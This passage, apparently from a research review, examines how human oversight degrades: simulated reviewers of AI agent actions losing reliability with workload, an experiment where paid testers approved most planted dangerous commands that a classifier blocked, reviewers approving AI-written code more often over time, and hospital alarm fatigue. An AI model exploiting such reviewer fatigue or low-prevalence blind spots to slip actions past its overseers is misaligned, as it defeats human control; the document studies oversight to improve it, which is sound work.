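These are the penalties for which escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty when the reviewer was perfect. The simulation then gives the reviewer a capacity, which is the number of reviews the reviewer can do while still catching every dangerous action. Each review after that lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the floor at the 65th review.

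| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the guard let 42% of dangerous actions through when it escalated 64% of all actions, compared with 57% when it escalated everything. The study acknowledges that it assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it. The advantage of escalating less follows from that curve, so the simulation can't be evidence that real reviewers behave this way.

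The mix of actions also matters. Of the 125 actions, 83 were dangerous, meaning they needed approval or blocking. Even if a perfect guard escalated only those 83, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still let about 37% of them through under the assumed curve. So most of the 42% loss at the best setting comes from giving one person too many real dangers, and a better guard could remove only a small part of it. In an ordinary stream, where perhaps one item in 500 matters, false alarms would take up nearly all of the reviewer's capacity, and a better filter could help much more.

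Two other assumptions make the reviewer look worse than necessary. First, reliability depends on the total number of reviews so far, so taking a break doesn't restore it. Second, the reviewer handles actions in the order they arrive. Someone who could wait and start with the riskiest 25 would give those the best attention, although an agent that has stopped to ask for permission may not be able to wait. Another assumption favors the reviewer, because the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh.

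### Congestion as a reason to check less

Reviewers may also check less thoroughly because other work is waiting. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, described earlier, the threshold for checking an AI draft is θ / (κK). The loss from delaying other work, θ, depends on the queue, which in turn depends on how much checking the team does.

The average wait in the queue is

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ((1 + *c*²) / 2) × average time per task,

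where ρ is the share of the time the team is busy and *c*² measures how much task times vary. The first factor is 1 for a team that is busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. An extra minute spent on one draft therefore delays other work far more when the team is already busy. Bartolucci and Vivo look for the value of θ at which the two sides agree, so that the amount of checking it justifies produces a queue with exactly that cost of delay.

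In the earlier example, where a riskier stream of drafts raised the threshold from about 11% to about 33%, the team also became less thorough with the drafts it did check. The best review time for a draft with error probability *p* is

(1 / κ) × log(κK*p* / θ).

If the team follows this formula, every draft it checks ends up with a remaining chance of error equal to the threshold. For a draft that starts with a 50% chance of error, the review removes about 79% of that risk in the safer stream and about 34% in the riskier stream, where the reviewer spends nearly three-quarters less time on it. That is a larger drop than the one from 95% to 70% in the worked case.

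If the costs in the model are right, this reviewer is doing what is best for the whole team. A manager who is unhappy with a 33% threshold can add staff or decide that the other work can wait. Telling reviewers to be more careful would only make the queue longer.

Misses can also make the queue worse, because some return as complaints or repairs. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI drafts reduced the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few drafts came back needing long repairs. This made task times so uneven that the average wait grew when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrived per hour. Above that rate, a team working entirely by hand was so close to overload that the time saved mattered more than the unevenness.

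*When AI Is Not Enough*, by Cai and Zychlinski, models a different kind of queue, in which an AI system sorts medical scans into suspected positives and suspected negatives and radiologists read both groups. A miss therefore usually delays a diagnosis rather than preventing it, though some patients leave before anyone reads their scan. Cai and Zychlinski assume that radiologists may need longer when the AI's label is wrong, because they have to overcome its influence and document the correction. A false alarm can then take longer to read than the same scan would have taken without AI. They find that, in extreme cases, a department may do better without AI triage.

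### What would have to be measured

A designer who knew how a reviewer's reliability falls with workload could choose both how many items to flag and which ones. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) gives a procedure for this. For each possible workload, the software uses the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates at that workload to calculate how much the expected loss on each item would fall if the reviewer decided it instead. It selects the items with the largest reductions, then chooses the workload with the lowest total expected loss.

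Kaza and colleagues measured those rates by asking volunteers to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects on a simulated radar screen in two minutes. The results fitted fairly well with a simple account in which each object took about 12 seconds, so people classified ten properly and the software assigned the rest more or less by coin toss. Participants could rest between rounds, so the results reflect running out of time rather than fatigue. The researchers also discarded the data of 10 of the 28 participants for completing less than 55% of the tasks, and the workload may have affected those people most.

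All of these models assume the form of the human response, but they differ on its cause. Reviewers might do worse because they have handled many flags, because few of the flags are real, or because other work is waiting. The second possibility resembles Hale and Glendon's idea, described in Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, that people who have had false alarms come to assume the next alarm is false too.

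The right fix depends on the cause. If eight reviewers shared setting A's 518 flags, each would get about 65, roughly as many as one reviewer gets in setting B. This should solve the problem if the cause is the number of flags. But each reviewer would still see only two or three real items a day, so hiring seven more people won't solve it if the cause is that real items are rare.

An experiment could separate these two explanations by giving one group 66 flags with 16 real items, a second group 66 flags with two or three real items, and a third group 518 flags with 19 real items. If the second group does as badly as the third, rarity is the more likely cause. The experiment would be slow, because estimating a recognition rate of about 80% to within five percentage points requires roughly 250 real items, or about 100 days of work for a reviewer who sees two or three a day. Planting known items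 would be quicker, but it would also reduce the rarity being studied.

Logs from working teams could answer some of the remaining questions. They would need to record the time spent on each flag, its position in the shift, the length of the queue and whether the item later came back as a problem. Comparing the last flags before a break with the first ones after it would show whether reviewers recover. A filter's accuracy is a poor substitute for these records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

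Most of the models also assume that every item has a correct answer. When *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Because labels can differ this much between reviewers, a reviewer who approves more actions late in the day might be tired or might have become more pragmatic. An experimenter could tell which by showing the same person some of the same actions again the next morning.

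## Controlled experiments on people who answer alarms

People answer alarms more often when more of the alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so when a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% or so answered every alarm or none.

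Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true, a person who answers a quarter of them at random makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. Someone who thinks a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm should answer every one. Answering a quarter at random is never better than both ignoring every alarm and answering every alarm.

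In the earlier example of a filter with two settings, a reviewer who matched probabilities would open about 19 of setting A's 518 flags and 16 of setting B's 66. If they chose those flags at random, they would find, on average, fewer than one of A's 19 important items and about four of B's 16. Real reviewers should do better because they can often see a sender or subject line before opening a flag. Bliss and colleagues also tested no alarms as unreliable as A's. Still, matching could lead reviewers to find fewer important items with the more sensitive setting, even without fatigue.

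### Compliance and reliance

Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is relaxing while the alarm is silent. This leads to the testable prediction that compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often there is a problem when the alarm is silent. If an alarm is often false but never misses a problem, a sensible operator would respond to it slowly and ignore the raw data while it is silent.

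Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article the next year. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. There were 80 rounds of 30 seconds each, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of rounds. One gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

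| Alarm | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells a failure from normal running. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two bell curves in the earlier model of a reviewer. Students whose alarm gave many false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. They agreed with 93% of its true alarms and only 35% of its false ones, so they didn't ignore it, but they seem to have checked the gauge each time before answering.

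Contrary to the prediction, they also steered worse before any alarm had sounded. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent. Misses affected only reliance, as predicted. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to a triage filter, because misses did little harm in this experiment. Students with the miss-prone alarm kept an eye on the gauge and caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, but someone whose filter has hidden an email has no gauge to watch. One group also heard 72 alarms while the other heard eight, and the interruptions may have been distracting in themselves. Each group had only eight students.

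Later experiments partly support this. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits. Before each grid, a red cue warned that the 3 was there or a green cue indicated that it wasn't. When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, the students gave the green cues no weight either, though 90% of those were right. The accuracy of the green cues had no measurable effect on how students treated the red ones. The students learned the right answer after every grid, which made both kinds of error equally visible, so the difference can't be due simply to false alarms being easier to notice.

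*No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) did not find the same asymmetry in a simulated baggage-screening task. Participants reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with one prone to false alarms, but neither their speed nor their accuracy showed that false alarms were worse in general.

Perceived risk may explain some of the disagreement. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, gave 72 students a similar digit search and let them give up two points for a second look. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. The researchers told some students that the task was cancer screening and others that it was sorting two types of tissue. With an aid prone to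 false alarms, students screening for cancer often looked again after both kinds of cue, while those sorting tissue looked again less than any other group. People therefore don't always ignore unreliable alarms. If the stakes seem high and the penalty for checking is small, they may check more of everything, which is safer but uses up review capacity.

In most of these experiments, people could still see whatever the aid had passed over, but *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) included a condition that hid it. Eighteen graduate students screened X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In one of three modes, the aid hid every bag it judged safe. At 90% accuracy, this would hide 66 of every 100 bags, including three of the 30 with forbidden items. The 90% group rated this mode above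 the two that hid nothing, although they could not have found those three items while using it. The 70% group considered it unacceptable. With six people in each group, only one of the five ratings showed a difference that was unlikely to be chance.

Zhou also tested graded warnings, a simple way to attach a score to each flag. When the aid was 90% accurate, students who saw four levels of warning had a sensitivity of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. Students who saw only "danger" or "safe" did slightly better than the aid. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a score may not help reviewers who second-guess a system that is already better than they are.

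### Why people overlook rare targets

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Wolfe and colleagues brought this prevalence effect to wide attention in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In a typical experiment, a person looks at one picture after another and reports whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. The experimenter changes only the share of pictures that contain a target. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), lowering that share can raise miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%.

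Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of how people search pictures when 40–60% contain a target and when 1–30% do. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. This reluctance resembles that of the reviewer in the earlier model who demands stronger evidence because most flags are false. People may also stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

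Filtering makes important items less rare, since they make up 0.2% of the original stream, 3.7% of setting A's flags and 24% of setting B's. Someone who reads only the flags should therefore overlook a smaller share of the important items in front of them than someone who reads everything. But lowering the threshold to catch more important items makes them rarer among the flags. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2–5% of pictures, a range that includes setting A's 3.7%. If setting A's reviewer missed 30% of the flagged important items, the recognition rate would be the 70% assumed earlier, and A would catch fewer important items than B.

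The effect also applies to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening phone game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A security analyst who sees phishing emails every day could overlook an unfamiliar kind of attack, even if attacks are common overall.

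The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when researchers told people after every picture whether they had been right, which happens in few jobs. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, possibly because journals published striking results and not dull ones. In some experiments where people classified items one at a time without feedback, they stretched a category to include milder cases as it became rarer, which is the opposite effect.

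Judging whether a flagged message matters resembles classification at least as much as it resembles searching a picture. A person who opens a flagged email and finds a newsletter learns at once that the flag was false, and might take later flags less seriously. A person who approves an AI agent's commands rarely learns whether the decision was right, and might become more or less willing to approve them.

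Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. The effect did disappear when experimenters asked which object looked most like the target, rather than whether a target was present, but it came back when they then asked whether that object really was a target. Ranking items by how suspicious they look may therefore help reviewers choose what to look at, but someone still has to decide what to do about the top item.

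Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a T among L shapes in 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained a T. When they added 50 pictures with feedback, either in a single block or scattered through the task, the students found more of the real Ts with almost no increase in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind was greater when it made up a larger share of the planted targets. An employer who plants fake phishing emails might therefore make staff better at spotting similar emails but do little to help them detect forged invoices.

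### The false alarms that survive a strict threshold

Raising the threshold tends to remove the most easily recognised false alarms first. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much harder the remaining ones are to spot in face recognition. A false alarm here is a software match between photographs of two different people, which a human reviewer is supposed to notice.

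The study had 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs of photographs chosen using one of four commercial algorithms. Three pairs showed the same person. The other nine showed different people whom the algorithm would have matched at some security setting, with three pairs from each of three ranges:

| Security range | Wrong matches by the algorithm at the range's two ends | Reviewers' sensitivity (d′) |
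|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.81 |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1.70 |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.24 |

Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lower range and 21% of those from the higher one. Their errors more than doubled, while detection fell from 91.5% to 79%. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly say in one place that detection fell by more than half. Most people finished within ten minutes and saw the pairs in random order, so the difference arose because the higher-range pairs were harder, not because of fatigue or a growing habit of accepting matches.

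The stricter setting still leaves far fewer errors in total. Among a million comparisons of different people, about 900 would fall in the lower range and nine in the higher one. At the reviewers' error rates, about 77 from the lower range and two from the higher would get past both the software and the person. Both numbers are probably too high, because the researchers picked the most similar faces in each range. The result doesn't justify loosening the threshold, but it does show that a reviewer who removes nine errors in ten at one setting may not do so at another.

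The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. If their decisions had been final, the check would have removed false alarms but created many misses. The rejection rate might be lower in practice, because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people and the volunteers may have come to expect a mismatch. They also did not know what the algorithm had decided. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that seeing its decision could make reviewers less likely to catch its mistakes.

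Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold across the four algorithms, though the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who compares only the algorithms' accuracy could choose one whose mistakes are unusually hard for people to see.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The largest recent experiment on people who approve an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that on several plans a classifier would check commands instead and block those it classified as dangerous. The announcement compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers.

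Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text was different. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

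| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but 5% of those it let through, so the human check was weakest where it could have added most to the classifier. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this kind of correlation.

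The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which is some evidence that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers. The comparison would be fair if the command appeared at a random point, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. If its position depended on how a session went, the testers who reached 50 prompts might have been the ones who approved things fastest, or who had different tasks. Even with random positions, the experiment couldn't separate fatigue from learning that danger is rare, because approving 50 safe commands could cause both.

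The 13.6% figure is also hard to interpret without the testers' false-alarm rate. A tester who blocked 13.6% of all prompts at random would score the same as one who read them carefully and objected only to the worst. Users of Claude Code reject about 3% of permission requests in ordinary work. If the testers did the same, they were four or five times as likely to block a dangerous command as an ordinary one, so they weren't all answering without reading. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this experiment either, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

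The testers were probably less careful than an engineer would be with a company's live database, since they had no code of their own to lose, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product as it prepared to make it the default, and the announcement does not list the commands. These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the rate for working engineers, but weaker reasons to doubt that the classifier blocked more of these commands, because the gap is so large.

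People can do much better when they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 40,000 plays of an online game about approving commands. Players missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The commands and the players were different, and the game's author concedes that some prompts were ambiguous. For example, one command read a settings file where only some developers keep passwords for online services. Even so, the contrast suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised a dangerous command if they had been looking for one.

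### From an hour in the laboratory to months of work

Laboratory experiments are good at identifying causes. Dixon and colleagues gave one group of students false alarms and another group misses, so the students' later behaviour could hardly have caused the difference between the alarms. But their main task took 40 minutes and Zhou's session took about 45, so neither experiment could show whether people recover overnight, learn which flags to trust over several months, or change their habits after a miss that takes up a colleague's weekend. The participants were mostly students, and targets were usually far more common than in a real stream. In Dixon's experiment, for example, half the rounds contained a failure.

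Longer-term evidence agrees with the laboratory results but is harder to interpret. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. The paper therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Over seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's early reviews to 36.8% in their late ones. Reviewers also put less effort into comments, and code waited longer for review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, and the typical size of a change stayed the same. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a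 growing workload fits these results better than justified trust alone.

The 400 reviewers handled 11,429 reviews, or about one a week each, so whatever raised the approval rate did not require hundreds of prompts a day. But the higher rate doesn't show that reviewers missed more faults. The agents' code may have improved in ways that its size doesn't reflect, and nobody planted faulty changes to see whether reviewers would catch them.

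*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast-cancer screening workflow over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, to provide a comparison with laboratory conditions. Spreading the cases out kept cancer rare but made the estimate less precise. With only 50 cancers, the margin of error on the 30% is about 13 percentage points either way.

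## Field studies of alarms in hospitals, security teams and public health

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate, oxygen level or another vital sign crosses a set limit. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm from 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in total. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but about 381,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Nurse researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

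### Correct alarms that need no action

Even a correct alarm may need no response. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, among those they checked. Of these episodes, 93% ended too soon to need treatment, leaving only about 12 that did need it. For the nurse who has to check them, the other alarms are much like a security analyst's benign triggers.

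Better signal processing can remove an alarm caused by a loose electrode. But a brief, real episode will keep setting off the monitor unless the hospital changes the alarm limit or makes the monitor wait longer before sounding, and either change can delay an important warning.

An alarm can be valid and still need no intervention, so two statistics that seem to conflict can both be right. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which 71% of alarms were valid and another source for the claim that 85–99% need no intervention.

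Raw alarm counts are harder to compare. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit. Nearly half came from pumps, ventilators and other equipment that a study of bedside monitors would leave out. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, cite about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, more than four times the audible count from Drew and colleagues. A hospital should check which machines a count covers and whether it includes silent alarms before using it.

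### Earlier alarms and response times

The best-known evidence that needless alarms slow nurses down is a video study, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015). The researchers observed 36 nurses for 210 hours. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, nurses took longer to respond if the same patient had had 30 to 79 needless alarms in the previous two hours than if there had been fewer, and longer still if there had been 80 or more.

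Bonafide and colleagues said that alarm fatigue could explain this, but good judgement could too. A child whose monitor has sounded 80 times for nothing may have a loose sensor or limits that are too tight, so that child's next alarm is less likely to matter than another child's first. A nurse who walks more slowly to the child with the many false alarms may be taking this lower probability into account.

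If false alarms make a nurse less responsive in general, needless alarms from any patient should slow the nurse's response. If the nurse has instead learned that one patient's monitor is unreliable, only that patient's needless alarms should do so. In a larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide and colleagues counted the needless alarms each nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours and found no association with response time.

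Other results from the same study also suggest that nurses were prioritising. The median response took about ten minutes, but nurses responded to potentially lethal rhythm alarms in about one minute. They responded roughly twice as fast to patients who had already had an alarm that needed intervention. However, responses slowed over the shift, from about six minutes in the second hour to about 14 in the eleventh, which is harder to explain as good judgement. The nurses might have been tired or had more to do.

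The lack of an association doesn't prove that false alarms are harmless. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the 2017 study needed action, so for practically every nurse, more than 99% of alarms were needless. The study could compare nurses who had heard many needless alarms with nurses who had heard fewer, but it had no group whose alarms usually needed action. Such a group might have responded much faster to all alarms.

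### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, put cameras in the private rooms of ten infants in a Dutch neonatal unit for a total of 2,369 hours. The nurses carried handheld devices that received every critical alarm. If no nurse was in the room when an alarm sounded, one came within 90 seconds 26% of the time.

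The short duration of the alarms helps explain this low figure. Half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within 10 seconds, and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms within 6. Nurses who came within 90 seconds took a median of 55 seconds, so most of the time the problem had gone before anyone could have arrived. Nurses were more likely to come for alarms that lasted longer. They were also more likely to come for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and much less likely to come for a ventilator alarm.

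Nurses also responded more often to some infants than to others. The published figures imply that nurses outside the room came within 90 seconds for about 48% of the alarms from one infant with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but for only about 10% of those from an infant whose only listed problem was the breathing pauses common in premature babies. The second infant had the fewest alarms of all ten, so its own false alarms can hardly have made nurses less responsive. False alarms from other infants could have, since each nurse usually cared for two, but the researchers did not test the effect of earlier alarms.

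Joshi and colleagues defined an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse came within 90 seconds. An alarm that nurses wrongly ignored would therefore count as irrelevant. The study shows that nurses choose which alarms to answer, and on what basis, but it can't show how often they choose wrongly.

Nurses themselves give both explanations. Most of those Liu and colleagues interviewed at a Beijing hospital said that how quickly they responded depended on what the alarm might lead to, while some said that constant alarms left them overloaded, anxious and less responsive. For one nurse in Taiwan, ignoring an alarm was part of finding out whether it mattered. The nurse told Lu and colleagues that if an alarm rings too often, "you might ignore it but reset it later", and that if it keeps ringing at the new limit, something may be wrong with the patient.

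Prioritising can still cause misses. If one ward alarm in 100 needs action, a nurse who treats them all as routine will be right 99 times and late once. Whether a nurse is tired or guessing matters mostly because the remedies differ. Breaks or fewer patients would help a tired nurse, but one who is guessing needs better information, such as the patient's waveforms, which more than half of the Dutch nurses wanted to see on their handheld devices.

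### What surveys of fatigue add

Many studies measure alarm fatigue with questionnaires. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, Ali and Alharbi (2024) gave 216 nurses at two hospitals in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, a 13-question questionnaire with a total score from 0 to 52.

| Share of alarms needing no action | Average fatigue score |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 27.6 |
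| 30–50% | 31.2 |
| Above 70% | 35.4 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about as large as the standard deviation across all the nurses, so it isn't trivial. If false alarms cause fatigue, we would expect such a gap. But the nurses reported both numbers themselves, and fatigue could instead affect their estimates of false alarms, since an exhausted nurse may be quicker to dismiss an alarm as needless. The survey did not compare these estimates with the hospitals' alarm logs.

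A fatigue score also doesn't show what a nurse does when an alarm sounds. In the Dutch unit, most nurses said that critical alarms were clinically relevant, and they did not feel that there were too many to handle. Video showed that they came promptly for about a quarter of them. From the questionnaire alone, someone might have concluded that the unit had no problem, or from the video alone, that its nurses had stopped caring. Surveys show how staff feel, which matters for burnout and staffing, but observed responses are much better evidence about misses.

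### Repeated reminders in medical records

Electronic medical records also alert doctors, for example when a patient is due for a test or when two drugs may interact. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) uses the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to compare two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians might be overloaded with work and information, or seeing the same alerts repeatedly might have desensitised them.

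Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Workload alone had no detectable effect. When the clinic introduced a new alert, acceptance did not decline over time, although a decline would be expected if mere exposure dulled people's responses.

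These results resemble those from the children's hospital, in that repeated warnings about the same patient seem to put people off. A doctor who sees for the fourth time that a patient is due for a vaccine may remember that the patient refused it the first three times. A high rate of dismissed reminders is therefore weak evidence that doctors are missing things. The software could record the refusal and wait a year before repeating the reminder, which would remove a needless flag without changing the threshold for anyone else.

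### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis prediction is closer to AI triage because a statistical model combines many measurements into a score. The most widely studied example is the model that Epic, a large US supplier of medical-record software, sold to hundreds of hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

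At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%. Recall was 33% and the false-alarm rate was about 17%, so a flag only doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis. In setting A, a flag multiplied the odds by 19. No choice of threshold can fix this, because one low enough to catch the missing two-thirds of cases would flag a large share of the hospital's patients.

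The alerts caught 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given them antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. This number matters most to a hospital, because an alert about a patient already under treatment takes up attention without preventing a miss. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem at the same hospital. When the researchers used only predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, the model ranked a random patient who developed it above a random patient who didn't 62% of the time. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had started to test or treat for sepsis, the figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than chance. The model seems to have learned partly from the doctors' own suspicions.

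Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but the model can also learn to base its predictions on local doctors' decisions. Evaluations of any successor therefore need to separate predictions made before treatment from those made after it.

A better model may help patients if clinicians respond to it. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom a different system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. But response times were not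 randomized. Clinicians may confirm an alert fastest when the signs of sepsis are clearest, and wards that respond quickly may also give better care in other ways.

### Deaths linked to alarms

Papers on alarm fatigue often open with a death count. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) write in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* that, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), neglected alarms caused 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004. They add that the agency investigated 73 alarm-related deaths over four months in 2010, 33 of which involved bedside monitors.

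Both counts come from searches of MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems reported by manufacturers, hospitals and others. A report means somebody linked a death to a device and its alarm. It doesn't establish that the device or the staff caused the death, and the FDA warns against using the database to calculate how often such events happen. Hospitals may leave some deaths unreported and report others twice. "Alarm-related" is also much broader than "neglected", since it includes alarms that never sounded.

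The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, keeps a separate collection of serious incidents. Its 2013 safety alert on medical device alarms reported 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Contributing factors included alarms that someone had wrongly turned off (36 events), missing or inadequate alarm systems (30), alarms that staff could not hear everywhere (25) and wrong settings (21). Fatigue might explain why staff turned alarms off, but not why they couldn't hear them. The Joint Commission then made alarm safety one of its national goals for 2014, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*.

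Such reports can show that a certain kind of accident happens, and how. In the first that Ali and Alharbi mention, from 1974, a nurse ignored the alarm on a machine for controlling body temperature and the patient was burned. One well-documented case is enough to justify looking for the same weakness elsewhere. But the reports leave out every patient whom an alarm saved, so nobody can use them to work out whether a hospital should have more alarms or fewer.

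### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

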